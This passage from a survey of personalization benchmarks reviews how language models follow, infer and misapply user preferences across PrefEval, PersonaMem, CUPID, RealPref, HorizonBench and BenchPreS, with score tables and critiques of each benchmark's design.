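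Retrieval also worked much better for some topics than for others. At 300 turns, Claude 3 Sonnet with retrieval followed 88% of hotel preferences, 38% of restaurant preferences and 26% of dietary preferences. This is probably because retrieval searches by similarity. A remark about historic hotels resembles a question about hotels in Rome, but a remark about a peanut allergy has less in common with a question about Thai restaurants. The weakness is serious because mistakes about food can be the most dangerous in the benchmark, though PrefEval's average gives a severe allergy the same weight as a dislike of floral dresses.

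When the program retrieved ten exchanges instead of five, it found the planted preference more often, but the answers were no better. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra exchanges distract the model, which would fit the results on LaMP, where retrieving too many records made answers worse.

Two more elaborate prompts also did better than no prompt, but the simple reminder usually beat both. In the first, the model answers, criticizes its answer and rewrites it. In the second, it sees five worked examples of how to take a preference into account. At 300 turns, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 21.6% with self-criticism, 25.6% with worked examples and 54.9% with the reminder. Llama 3 70B was an exception at ten turns, scoring 87.0% with self-criticism and 45.7% with the reminder.

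The error types support the distinction between lost and unused preferences. Without a prompt, models mostly gave generic recommendations and mentioned no preference. With one, these errors became less common and others appeared. Some replies named the right preference but broke it anyway, so the model had found the preference and tried to use it but failed to follow it. Others invented a preference or claimed to have no information about the user. These last two errors became more frequent as conversations grew longer, as expected if the preference is lost, since a model that has to respect a preference it can't find can only guess or admit that it doesn't know.

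### The multiple-choice version

PrefEval also has a version that needs no judge. The model has to answer the question by picking the only one of four options that fits the user's preference.

Scores are much higher in this version. Without an added reminder, the two Claude 3 models chose correctly 92% to 95% of the time when the conversation was about 200 tokens long, and 46% to 53% of the time at about 84,000 tokens. Guessing would give 25%. The task is easier partly because the correct answer is among the options shown and partly because the question mentions the user's preference. It therefore tests little of what Zhao and colleagues call proactiveness. Even so, adding a reminder raised the scores at 84,000 tokens to between 76% and 82%.

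Fu and colleagues used implicit multiple-choice items to test their own method. In the scores they list, three 2024 models got 27% to 37% without the reminder, which is not far above guessing, and 84% to 91% with it.

Zhao and colleagues recommend multiple choice as an efficient substitute for the open version because the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.73. They calculated it from the averages for six models, five methods and 12 conversation lengths. Much of the agreement could come simply from both scores falling as conversations get longer and rising with a reminder. The correlation doesn't show whether the two versions would rank a group of models in the same order. Self-criticism, for example, helped a great deal in open answers but did worse than no prompt on multiple choice for the Claude models and one Mistral model, apparently because a model that couldn't find the preference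 switched to another option at random.

Guo and colleagues found signs in their own benchmark that models may pick whichever option is the odd one out. The same shortcut could work on PrefEval. For example, a model could pick the one modern hotel from a list with three historic ones without remembering the user's preference. The low unprompted scores on implicit items suggest that the 2024 models didn't use this shortcut much, but newer ones might.

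### Preferences that the user does not announce

Implicit preferences were usually harder to follow. The next table shows accuracy in open answers at ten turns, with the reminder in every case.

| Model | Explicit | Choice-based | Persona-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.0% | 90.6% | 93.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.7% | 80.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84.5% | 67.3% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.7% | 49.6% | 21.4% |
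| Mistral 7B | 89.6% | 68.7% | 72.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 93.4% | 75.6% | 84.9% |

The two Mistral models did worse on the choice-based form, while Llama and Claude 3 Haiku did worse on the persona-driven one. At 300 turns, the form no longer affected Claude 3 Sonnet's score, which was about 55% on all three. At that length, the difficulty seems to be finding the preference, however the user expressed it.

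A model can follow the preference in some of the implicit items without inferring anything from the user's choices. The librarian who needs gluten-free snacks because of a severe intolerance states the preference outright, though in the middle of a conversation about something else. In one choice-based item, a user who can't eat spicy food picks a mild Italian restaurant and adds that the other options seem too spicy.

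The items with fewer hints have the opposite problem. Someone who picks *Horizon Zero Dawn* over three games with pixel art may dislike pixel art, or may simply want a big open world. Zhao and colleagues accept that the choice doesn't always identify the preference with certainty, but argue that the resulting errors must be tolerable because the best methods reach about 90% in short conversations. That is reasonable evidence that most items are solvable. It is weaker evidence of how well models infer a preference from a bare choice, because some users give their reasons.

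### Additional and conflicting preferences

Real users have more than one preference. Zhao and colleagues tested this case by spreading additional preferences on other topics through the conversation and then asking a question about the first one. Perhaps unexpectedly, the more preferences they added, the more often Claude 3 Sonnet followed the first, and two Mistral models showed the same general pattern. The researchers suspect that a conversation full of preferences leads a model to pay more attention to all of them.

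Models also followed a preference more often when it contradicted an earlier one than when it was the only one in the conversation. In these 100-turn conversations, a user might ask for detailed summaries of papers and later for concise ones. For three of the four models, adding a conflicting preference helped more than adding an unrelated one. The suggested explanation is that the two conflicting statements draw attention to the same subject, such as the length of summaries.

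This doesn't show that models handle changes of mind well in general. The correct answer was always the more recent statement, so a model that favored whatever it read last would have done well. The user also stated both preferences explicitly, whereas people whose tastes change may never say so.

A standard PrefEval item places a single preference among up to 300 turns of other people's chat, whereas real users mention likes and dislikes all the time. If the first finding holds and additional preferences make each one easier to follow, an assistant may do better with real users than PrefEval's main results suggest.

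### Training a model to use what it can find

If models mostly fail to use preferences they can find, a small amount of training should help a lot. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Mistral 7B. They collected the model's own answers to questions asked right after the preference, with the reminder added, and then trained the model on these answers. In some versions of the training data, they inserted five or ten turns of unrelated chat before the question. They trained on 16 of the 20 topics and tested on the other four.

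Without any reminder, the trained model beat every prompting method, including retrieval, on the new topics. Inserting ten turns of chat during training also helped in conversations of up to 70 turns. Mistral 7B generated the training answers itself, so it can hardly have learned anything new about hotels or diets. It could already follow preferences when reminded, and training taught it to do so without the reminder.

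The training used only explicit preferences, but its effects carried over to the implicit forms. The next table gives unprompted accuracy with five turns of unrelated chat.

| Topic | Form | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | Persona-driven | 1.8% | 55.4% |
| Restaurants | Choice-based | 3.6% | 14.3% |
| Hotels | Persona-driven | 14.8% | 74.1% |
| Hotels | Choice-based | 11.1% | 51.9% |

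Training on stated preferences improved results more on the persona-driven form than on the choice-based form. This makes sense if the persona-driven preferences are in fact stated explicitly, but in passing. The choice-based form requires the model to work out what the user's choices have in common, and this training gives it no practice at that.

Training of this kind could also teach a model to apply preferences where they aren't relevant. PrefEval can't detect this because the preference is relevant to every question. *PairPref* (2026) tests for it separately, using pairs of situations where the same preference should count in one but not the other.

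### Scores of newer models

PrefEval's leaderboard lists no model newer than 2024, so it doesn't show whether the problem has gone away. No PrefEval scores for the flagship models of 2025 and 2026 seem to have been published elsewhere. The newer results come from smaller models, in papers that use PrefEval to test training methods or memory systems.

In the most recent result, *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, followed 44.7% of preferences before any additional training, averaged over the three forms. The scores from 2024 were much lower, but results from different setups aren't directly comparable because accuracy in PrefEval depends so much on the amount of unrelated chat.

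Their training method raised the score to 75.4%, while the best competing method reached 56.5%. The model writes several answers to each question, and a frozen copy of the same model compares them in pairs. For each pair, the copy lists evidence that would favor one answer over the other and checks whether the conversation contains it. The answer with the most support earns a reward, so the method needs no human labels. The gain suggests that before training, the model could often recognize the better answer when it had to check the evidence, but didn't reliably write it. The reminder revealed the same gap in 2024 between what a model can do and what it usually does.

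*Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on PrefEval with 50 turns of unrelated chat. Most of the systems used Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model.

| Method | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation in the prompt | 32.4% | 25.9% |
| Retrieval | 47.4% | 32.4% |
| Mem0, a memory system | 57.6% | 46.4% |
| HiPS, the new system | 89.2% | 69.4% |

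HiPS reads the conversation in pieces of about 4,000 tokens, updates a short set of notes after each piece, and answers the question from the notes. Han and colleagues trained it on PersonaMem rather than PrefEval, so it can't have learned PrefEval's format. The notes should help with both failures, because they shorten the text the model has to search and make it obvious that the listed facts about the user matter. The gap between explicit and implicit preferences remains about 20 points, perhaps because a system that doesn't recognize a choice as evidence of a preference won't record that preference.

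The original failure therefore persists in small models that receive the whole conversation and no further help. For the largest models, the best clue is o1-preview, which respected half of the restaurant preferences at ten turns, when no other model respected more than 11%. Reasoning before answering may have solved much of the problem in short conversations, but in long ones o1-preview still failed 86% of the time without a reminder. Only a new test could show whether its successors do better. HorizonBench, by Li and colleagues, covers newer models, but its preferences change over time, so a low score there could have a different cause.

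### How the design shapes the scores

Zhao and colleagues chose questions that a generic answer would get wrong, so a model that ignores the preference rarely passes by luck. The unrelated chat is meant to imitate how real conversations change subject, and it lets the researchers vary the distance between preference and question without changing anything else. They also contrast PrefEval with older tests of long inputs, in which the model is asked to find a fact. In PrefEval, the model has to recognize that the preference matters without being asked about it.

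These are good reasons for a test meant to expose a weakness, but its scores don't measure how often the weakness appears in ordinary use. If one in twenty of a person's questions were like those in PrefEval, and a model got 90% of them wrong, it would break a preference in 4.5% of its answers. Nobody knows the real proportion of such questions, which presumably varies a lot between people. Someone with several allergies who often asks for recipes would encounter the problem far more often than someone who mainly wants help with code.

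PrefEval's longest conversations are also unusual. Guo and colleagues found that chats in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, average about 2.5 turns, and only 3.7% are longer than ten. So for a single conversation, PrefEval's most relevant result is the drop within the first five turns rather than the scores at 300. The longer tests are more relevant to assistants that draw on months of earlier conversations, although such assistants usually store summaries or search their records instead of rereading everything.

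Filling the conversation with other people's chat makes the preference easier to find, because little else is likely to concern the same subject. A real user who cares about hotels has probably discussed several trips, so a model would have to pick out the remark about historic buildings from everything else they said about travel. But the random chat also removes any sign that one person is speaking throughout. Questions about a programming error, a poem and a legal problem, each in a different style, don't seem to come from a single user, and a model might reasonably give less weight to what "the user" said 200 turns ago. Zhao and colleagues could test this by using one real person's conversations instead of many people's.

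## Generated long histories with implicit and changing preferences

PrefEval inserts one preference into a history of other people's chats. PersonaMem, CUPID, RealPref and HorizonBench build the history around a single simulated user with a job, a past and dozens of preferences. A model may have to infer a preference from remarks in several conversations, or detect that it applies only in some situations or has changed since the user last mentioned it.

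The added realism makes the reference answers less certain. A user's preference is clear when she says outright that she dislikes historic hotels, but if a language model decides that a new job has changed how she likes to receive advice, the reference answer is only as reliable as that decision and the clues in the conversation.

### PersonaMem: profiles that change

For the first version of PersonaMem, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 20 users, each with a timeline of events and tastes that change for a reason. One user likes pizza until a gluten allergy makes them look for other food. GPT-4o then wrote conversations for each stretch of the timeline, covering 15 subjects from cooking to therapy. Joining 10, 20 or 60 of these conversations gives histories of roughly 32,000, 128,000 or a million tokens. In the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, the wrong options are irrelevant to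 the user or out of date.

GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did best among 15 models, with 52% each on the 128,000-token histories. Guessing would give 25%. The averages over all 15 models differ widely by type of question:

| What the reply has to do | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recall why a preference changed | 72% |
| Recount how a preference has changed over time | 62% |
| Recall a fact the user shared | 46% |
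| Acknowledge the user's latest preference | 43% |
| Recommend something that fits the current preference | 43% |
| Apply what is known about the user to a new subject | 36% |
| Suggest something the user has not tried | 18% |

Models were better at recounting a change than at acting on it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that going through every update makes a model consider the user's current preferences. Some of the difference may come from the answer options, since a wrong reason for a change is probably easier to rule out than a plausible but outdated recommendation. The 18% is below chance, perhaps because models favor options that are familiar from the history, which is a mistake when the user wants something new.

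Users in this version mostly state their preferences. In *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), users reveal them indirectly during everyday tasks. For instance, a user might ask for help wording an email that happens to mention what they like to eat. The benchmark has 1,000 simulated users and 5,000 test questions. According to its abstract, frontier models reached only 37% to 48% accuracy.

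The models were most accurate when a preference fit the stereotype for the user's background (48.9%), less accurate when it was neutral (41.6%) and least accurate when it went against the stereotype (33.0%). They evidently filled gaps in the evidence with assumptions about groups. They also attributed other people's preferences to the user. Accuracy fell to 17.5% when the history contained someone else's preferences, for example in a message the user had not written. Accuracy was lower for changed preferences (35.4%) than for stable ones (40.1%), but the results for changed preferences varied so much that the difference may not be real.

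Cutting the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 did not significantly improve results, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to interpret the clues rather than to handle the length. They are probably right, though the material they removed was coding and mathematics, which a model can easily recognize as irrelevant to someone's taste in food.

Training helped considerably. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, trained with rewards for correct answers on 18,000 questions about other simulated users, scored 53.8%, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat. A version that read the history in pieces and kept notes of about 2,000 tokens scored 55.2%. The histories therefore contain clues that a model can learn to use. But GPT-5 wrote both the training and test questions, so the small model may have learned how GPT-5 tends to hide clues or phrase wrong options.

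### CUPID: preferences tied to a context

The histories in CUPID are short, with eight earlier sessions totaling about 8,200 tokens, so length doesn't explain low scores. The hard part is working out which sessions matter. Each session begins with a request that names a person, place, tool or activity, such as a researcher's co-author. A simulated user then criticizes the assistant's drafts, hinting at a preference without stating it, until a draft fully satisfies that preference.

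Kim and colleagues made 252 histories of each of three kinds, 756 in all:

- In a consistent history, an earlier session has the same context and the same preference as the new request.
- A contrastive history adds a session in which the user wants the opposite in another context.
- A changing history adds an older session in which the user wanted the opposite in the same context.

The model has to name the preference behind the new request. A typical preference has about three parts, so GPT-4o breaks the true preference and the model's guess into checklists and compares them. Precision is the share of the guess that matches the true preference, and recall is the share of the true preference that the guess covers. Partial matches count as half.

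None of the ten models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, averaged more than 50% precision or 65% recall when guessing users' preferences. Suppose the researcher wants a paper to stress classical methods, cite original sources and avoid jargon, and a model guesses that she wants classical methods, original sources, short sentences and more diagrams. Two of its four guesses are right, so its precision is 50%, and it has found two of her three preferences, so its recall is 67%, which is about as well as any of the ten models did on average.

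Low precision matters to the user as much as low recall, because a model that acts on wrong guesses imposes requirements the user didn't ask for. Models that inferred preferences well also tended to write replies that satisfied them, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two scores.

CUPID simplifies context by having exactly one factor determine what the user wants in each session, and the user always names that factor in the opening request. A real researcher might be writing with a particular colleague for an unfamiliar journal under a tight deadline, and would have to weigh several preferences against one another.

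### RealPref: four degrees of explicitness

PrefEval's implicit items vary in how much they give away, which makes it hard to say what implicitness costs. For RealPref, Guo and colleagues wrote the same preference into the history in four ways:

1. The user states it directly in a single turn.
2. The user states it in the middle of a conversation about something else.
3. The user implies it through tone, metaphor or a rhetorical question.
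4. The user never states it but reports good and bad experiences over several sessions.

The benchmark has 100 simulated users and 1,300 preferences. Each user has ten preferences that appear in the history and three that don't but follow from the others. Someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics, for example, may also want eco-friendly cleaning products.

Seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote open answers, which Claude Sonnet 4 graded. Scores fell as the preference became less explicit and as the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. The decline was steepest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The other models used preferences so little in open answers that their scores had less room to fall, so the steeper decline doesn't mean that GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were the weakest.

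Scores depended on the distance between the user's conversations and the question, as well as on the length of the history. Guo and colleagues compared two histories of 142,000 tokens, one with unrelated chat spread among the user's conversations and the other with most of it at the end, just before the question. Scores were lower with the second. As in PrefEval, a simple reminder worked about as well as retrieval while the model could still find the preference, and retrieval worked best in the longest histories. Preferences that the model had to derive from other preferences were harder still. Each test was run only once, so the overall trends are more reliable than small differences between models.

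### HorizonBench: a change the user does not announce

In each of these benchmarks, a model that gives an outdated answer might have missed the newer evidence or might have seen it and failed to draw the conclusion. Li and colleagues designed HorizonBench to tell these failures apart. They start with the user's preferences and generate the conversations from them, so they know when each preference changed and why:

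1. The generator creates a user whose preferences are linked. A change of diet, for example, can affect the choice of restaurants and then plans with friends.
2. Life events occur over six months. Each has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences. If it does, a language model writes an event that would plausibly alter two to five linked preferences, and chooses the new values.
3. A short conversation mentions the event but not the new preferences. Later conversations are consistent with the new preferences and may express them.
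4. Once the user has not expressed a preference for at least 30 days, the generator can write a question about it. Five replies suit the situation, but only one fits the user's current preference. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old one.

Mei Ling Chen, one of the simulated users, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she responds well to comforting stories and asks for more. After several events over the next two months, including a fire at the restaurant and a national heritage award, she comes to prefer step-by-step plans. In December, the night before a radio debate, she asks the assistant for a "confidence jolt". The correct reply is a three-step plan. A story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall matches her earlier preference, and the other options offer reflective questions, quick tips or open-ended sympathy.

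The November 2026 version of the benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 users, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and Gemini 3 Flash. A history averages about 163,000 tokens. The preference has changed in 59% of the questions. Emotional support, joint storytelling and romance make up 74% of the occasions for conversation, in line with data on how people use AI companions. The scores therefore reflect performance in companionship more than in practical tasks such as spreadsheet work.

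### Results for 25 models

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate of the 25 models, at 52.8%. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate for blind guessing. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Model | All questions | Unchanged preferences | Changed preferences | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.8% | 54.8% | 51.3% | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.8% | 49.5% | 46.7% | 2.9 |
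| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2% | 45.3% | 38.4% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 25.7% | 23.9% | 1.8 |
| o3 | 16.5% | 18.8% | 14.9% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 15.4% | 12.2% | 3.2 |
| Average of 25 models | 26.3% | 27.9% | 25.1% | 2.7 |

Every model did worse on changed preferences. All the models answered the same questions, so the 25 results are not independent, but the average gap remains above zero when the analysis accounts for this (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.2 points).

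Li and colleagues also counted how often a wrong answer matched the user's outdated preference. If errors were spread evenly across the four wrong options, 25% would match it. The average was 29.2%, and all 25 models were above 25%.

Both effects are small in HorizonBench. On changed preferences, models picked the outdated reply in about 22 of every 100 questions, compared with the 19 or so expected if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong replies. If changed preferences had been as easy as unchanged ones, the average score on them would still have been only 28%, so most of the benchmark's difficulty does not come from preference changes.

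The excess of outdated answers also depends on which model wrote the questions. It was 38.2% for questions by o3, 25.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash's. So the overall result comes almost entirely from o3's questions, which make up less than a quarter of the benchmark. The accuracy gap varies less, from 2.5 to 2.9 points across the three models' questions.

Li and colleagues report that the pattern persists when they change the wording of the conversations, but they ran that test only on o3's questions. The result is also hard to interpret, because outdated answers rose from 38.2% of errors to 49.7% when users expressed their preferences more explicitly and to 58.8% when they expressed them less explicitly. The suggested explanation is that explicit wording makes the old preference more prominent, while implicit wording makes the new one harder to infer. The rewriting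 may also have introduced some other change.

Stronger support comes from shorter histories of about 95,000 tokens, in which the question followed within two weeks of the user's last mention of the preference. Scores on unchanged preferences rose slightly, as expected if those preferences were easier to find, but the gap between scores on unchanged and changed preferences widened to 5.7 points, and 47.7% of errors were outdated answers. Models seem more likely to rely on a recently stated preference even when it no longer holds, though the exact figures are uncertain because these histories contain only 233 questions on changed preferences.

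### The same evidence in a short history

The most informative experiment removes the need to search a long history. For 200 questions on changed preferences, Li and colleagues kept only the final conversation and those that express the old preference, mention the life event or later express the new preference. This shortened the typical history from 117,000 tokens to 5,300. In another version, the user says in one sentence added to the conversation about the event that the preference has changed, and names the new one. They tested two of the newest models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

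| What the model received | Astra: correct | Astra: outdated | Argon: correct | Argon: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations, change stated | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Neither model did better with only the relevant conversations than with the full 117,000-token history, which suggests that finding the evidence was not the main problem. The added sentence raised Astra's accuracy by 22 points and Argon's by 11.

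This table gives outdated answers as a share of all answers, including correct ones. With the full history, they make up 41% of Astra's wrong answers and 53% of Argon's, much further above 25% than the average for the 25 older models. Answers based on the old preference therefore account for a large part of the newest models' errors.

The added sentence affected results on Gemini 3 Flash's questions as well as o3's. It added 24 points for Astra and 16 for Argon on the Gemini questions, even though the older models had shown no excess of outdated answers there.

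A model could have gained from the sentence just by matching its words to one of the replies, so Li and colleagues also tried a paraphrase that avoids the key words. They could write a suitable paraphrase for 195 of the 200 questions. To check whether any extra sentence would help, they had the user mention clearing out an email inbox after the event.

| Added sentence | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
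|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 57.9% |
| States the new preference | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| Paraphrases the new preference | 44.6% | 64.6% |
| Mentions the inbox | 27.2% | 62.6% |

The result is clear for Astra, where the paraphrase worked nearly as well as the direct statement and the inbox had no effect. For Argon, the irrelevant sentence produced a gain of 4.6 points and the paraphrase a gain of 6.7, a difference too small to show that the content mattered. Perhaps any further mention of the event prompts Argon to reason about its consequences. The evidence that models fail to infer a change, even when they have all the information they need, therefore comes mainly from Astra.

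Astra also chose the wrong reply about half the time after the user had stated the change outright, which is a different and more basic failure. A lack of proactiveness can't explain it, because the task is to pick the reply that fits the user's preferences. When Astra read 5,000 reply options one at a time, it named the intended preference for 81.6% of them. It seems to have been able to identify the user's preference and what each reply offered, but not to match them reliably.

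### Why retrieval did not help

Retrieval improved results on the first PersonaMem and on RealPref's longest histories but lowered them on HorizonBench. Li and colleagues replaced the full history with ten turns, chosen by shared words (BM25), similarity of meaning or recency. The table gives accuracy on changed preferences. The full-history scores differ slightly from those given earlier, presumably because they come from a separate run.

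| Model | Full history | Shared words | Similar meaning | Most recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.1% | 42.2% | 40.3–40.6% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.3% | 27.5% | 24.8–25.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.1% | 17.5% | 17.8–18.0% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 16.3% | 15.2–15.3% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.3% | 18.0% | 17.5–17.6% | 14.1% |

As in some of PrefEval's food questions, the evidence often doesn't resemble the question. Mei Ling's request for confidence before a debate has little in common with a conversation about a kitchen fire, although the fire is part of the reason she now wants something different. The generator records where each change took place, so Li and colleagues could check whether the search returned the right conversation. Searching for shared words found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% for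 a random selection of the same size.

The test was somewhat harsh because the search returned only ten turns, fewer than 400 of the 163,000 tokens, and a broader search would have found more. But even a perfect selection of the relevant conversations did not help Astra or Argon, which suggests a limit to what better searching could achieve.

Storing summaries didn't solve the problem either. With the memory system Mem0, GPT-4.1 scored 19.9%, against 19.3% with the full history. When Astra and Argon took notes on the relevant conversations and answered from those notes, their scores dropped to 21.5% and 42.0%, even though they were instructed to record any preference that had changed and why. Notes can only help if the model recognizes the change while writing them. Otherwise, they keep the old preference and leave out the evidence against it. The small model trained on PersonaMem-v2 did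 benefit from its notes, so training on such changes might help here too, but nobody has shown this on HorizonBench.

### What the filter does to the scores

Scores below chance on HorizonBench result mostly from how Li and colleagues selected the questions. Only 9.4% of the 45,006 candidates passed the filter, which requires five models to fail without the full history.

If models that know nothing about the user tend to agree on which reply sounds best, the filter keeps a question only when that reply is wrong. A model that ignored the history would then score close to 0%, not the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. GPT-5's score of 13.5% therefore doesn't mean that reading the history made it worse than chance.

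Four of the five models used for filtering are among the 25 in the results. Because of this filtering, each of them got every question wrong without the history. With it, they scored between 15.3% (o4-mini) and 25.8% (Gemini 3 Flash). The history evidently helped, though part of the gain could be chance, because a model does not always give the same answer twice.

With a looser filter that admitted questions if at least three of the five models failed them, the average score was 38.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%. The 52.8% score, like PrefEval's scores, therefore measures performance on questions where the obvious reply is wrong, not how often an assistant would satisfy its users.

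The looser filter left the gap at 2.5 points, and outdated answers made up 54.3% of errors, more than under the strict filter. One possible reason is that the strict filter tends to keep questions with a very tempting generic reply, so models sometimes choose that reply when they would otherwise have chosen the outdated one. If so, 25% is a poor reference point, and the average of 29.2% may understate how often models rely on old preferences. A better reference would be how often models choose the outdated reply without seeing the history.

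### How certain the correct answers are

Checking a HorizonBench question in full requires reading a book-length history, so Li and colleagues tested the crucial step separately. For 60 questions, three annotators saw the user's profile, the old preference and what the user said about the life event, then chose which of five values described the user afterwards. The majority picked the designated value for 52 questions (86.7%), and all three picked it for 42.

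This is far above the 20% that guessing would give, which shows that the answers are not arbitrary. But on about one question in eight, most annotators did not reach the benchmark's answer from the same evidence. The annotators also had an easier task than the models, because they knew which preference and which event to consider, while a model has to connect the two itself.

Mei Ling's question shows that an answer can be disputable even if the change is clear. In September, when she supposedly preferred stories, she told the assistant that "the imagery and tiny steps really clicked", so she already liked steps. She may also want stories after a breakup and a plan before a debate, in which case her preferences depend on context, as in CUPID, and have not changed.

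However, disputable answers don't explain the main results. On the 42 questions where all three annotators agreed with the benchmark, the 25 models averaged 29.9%, little better than on the whole set, and 29.8% of their errors were outdated answers. Astra scored 33.3% on these questions and 57.1% when the user stated the change, while Argon scored 76.2% and 83.3% respectively. These figures are rough because the sample is small, but most models could not infer changes that all three annotators could.

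### How often real preferences change

The generator's settings are based on a 13-week study by Li and colleagues, in which 160 people completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. In each survey, they rated 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food to competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. Participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. In the next survey, they reported whether it had happened and rated the six again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

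The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this measure, 17.5% of 470 events changed preferences, and the 95% confidence interval (13.2% to 21.9%) includes the generator's 15%. The ratings that moved shifted by 3.64 points on average.

The share is 45.7% if a shift of at least two points counts as a change, but 6.6% if the shift must be at least four points. The study also doesn't show that the events caused the changes, because people rarely rate themselves identically two weeks apart and the calculation doesn't compare participants with people whose plans fell through. Participants reported delayed and cancelled events, which could have served as that comparison, but the researchers left them out of this estimate.

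The participants were also unusual. Nearly 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, almost all were under 40, and 80% were single. Their events were experiences planned for the next two weeks, which are likely to be milder than a fire or a promotion to chief executive. The study sets only the frequency and size of changes, while a language model still determines which new preference follows from which event.

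Taken at face value, the human data suggest that an assistant should usually keep its old assumptions when it hears about a new experience, since more than four in five events did not shift several preferences by that much. If the event was serious enough to raise doubts, a thoughtful person would probably ask. HorizonBench gives no credit for asking, because the model has to choose one of five replies. This matters most when the life event is the only evidence of the change, as in 109 of the 200 questions in the short-history experiment. Astra got 20.2% of those questions right, about the same as guessing. It got 35.2% right when the user had later expressed the new preference.

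*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) takes preference changes from real behavior instead of generating them. It starts with more than a million records of 200 users' social-media activity over 30 days, such as likes, comments and skipped posts. GPT-5.5 proposes up to three preferences that could explain each clear signal and keeps those that enough other records support. A lasting preference needs a score of at least 20, with one point for each deliberate action, such as a like, and half a point for each passive one, such as lingering on a post. If all the evidence is passive, the threshold is 50. GPT-5.5 then writes conversations, posts and calendar entries to match. The resulting histories average about 400,000 tokens.

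Preference changes in this benchmark come from the dates on the records, which is an advance over inventing them. But the 200 users are synthetic. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the activity of about ten people with similar interests and draws each user's records from the pool. An apparent change of taste may therefore be a shift from one person's activity to another's. Thirty days is also a short time to tell a lasting change from a passing interest, such as a week of hotel videos before a trip.

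## Tests of whether models misuse what they know about a user

PrefEval can't detect whether a model applies preferences where they are irrelevant, because the preference matters in all its questions. To detect this, a benchmark has to include questions where the right answer leaves the preference out, and score them separately. It also needs questions where the preference matters, since otherwise a model with no memory would score highest.

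### BenchPreS: personal tastes in formal letters

Yoon and colleagues presented BenchPreS at a 2026 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. The model receives a list of stored facts and preferences about a user and writes a message on the user's behalf to someone else, such as a tax agent, a landlord or an admissions committee. The benchmark pairs each of ten fictional users with 39 combinations of recipient and task, for a total of 390 messages.

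Each user has five preferences of kinds that people can set in ChatGPT: a role for the assistant to play, a format, a tone, markers such as emojis or bold type, and a nickname. One user might like answers from a comedian's perspective, and another might like them formatted as a school newsletter. On average, 1.7 of the five preferences suit a given message.

An LLM judge checks each message for each preference, which gives 1,950 decisions and two rates:

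misapplication rate = unsuitable preferences applied / all unsuitable preferences

appropriate application rate = suitable preferences applied / all suitable preferences

The next table is an invented example with ten messages, in which 17 preferences are suitable and 33 are not.

| Invented model | Suitable applied | Unsuitable applied | Appropriate application rate | Misapplication rate | Difference in points |
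|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies everything | 17 of 17 | 33 of 33 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Applies nothing | 0 of 17 | 0 of 33 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Somewhat selective | 15 of 17 | 14 of 33 | 88% | 42% | 46 |
| Very selective | 15 of 17 | 3 of 33 | 88% | 9% | 79 |

An adherence-only benchmark would report just the appropriate application rate. It would give the highest score to the model that applies everything and equal, lower scores to the two selective models.

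Yoon and colleagues tested ten models:

| Model | Appropriate application rate | Misapplication rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 26.5 |
| K-EXAONE 236B | 86.1% | 60.3% | 25.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 68.2% | 13.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.4% | 74.3% | 13.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 38.5% | 11.3 |
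| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.8% | 58.0% | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 82.9% | 84.6% | −1.8 |

GPT-5.2, the most selective model, applied two in five of the unsuitable preferences, and Gemini 3 Pro applied nearly all of them. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" and another described an empty rental history with a joke about a salad bar. All ten models could list every stored preference when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain the results.

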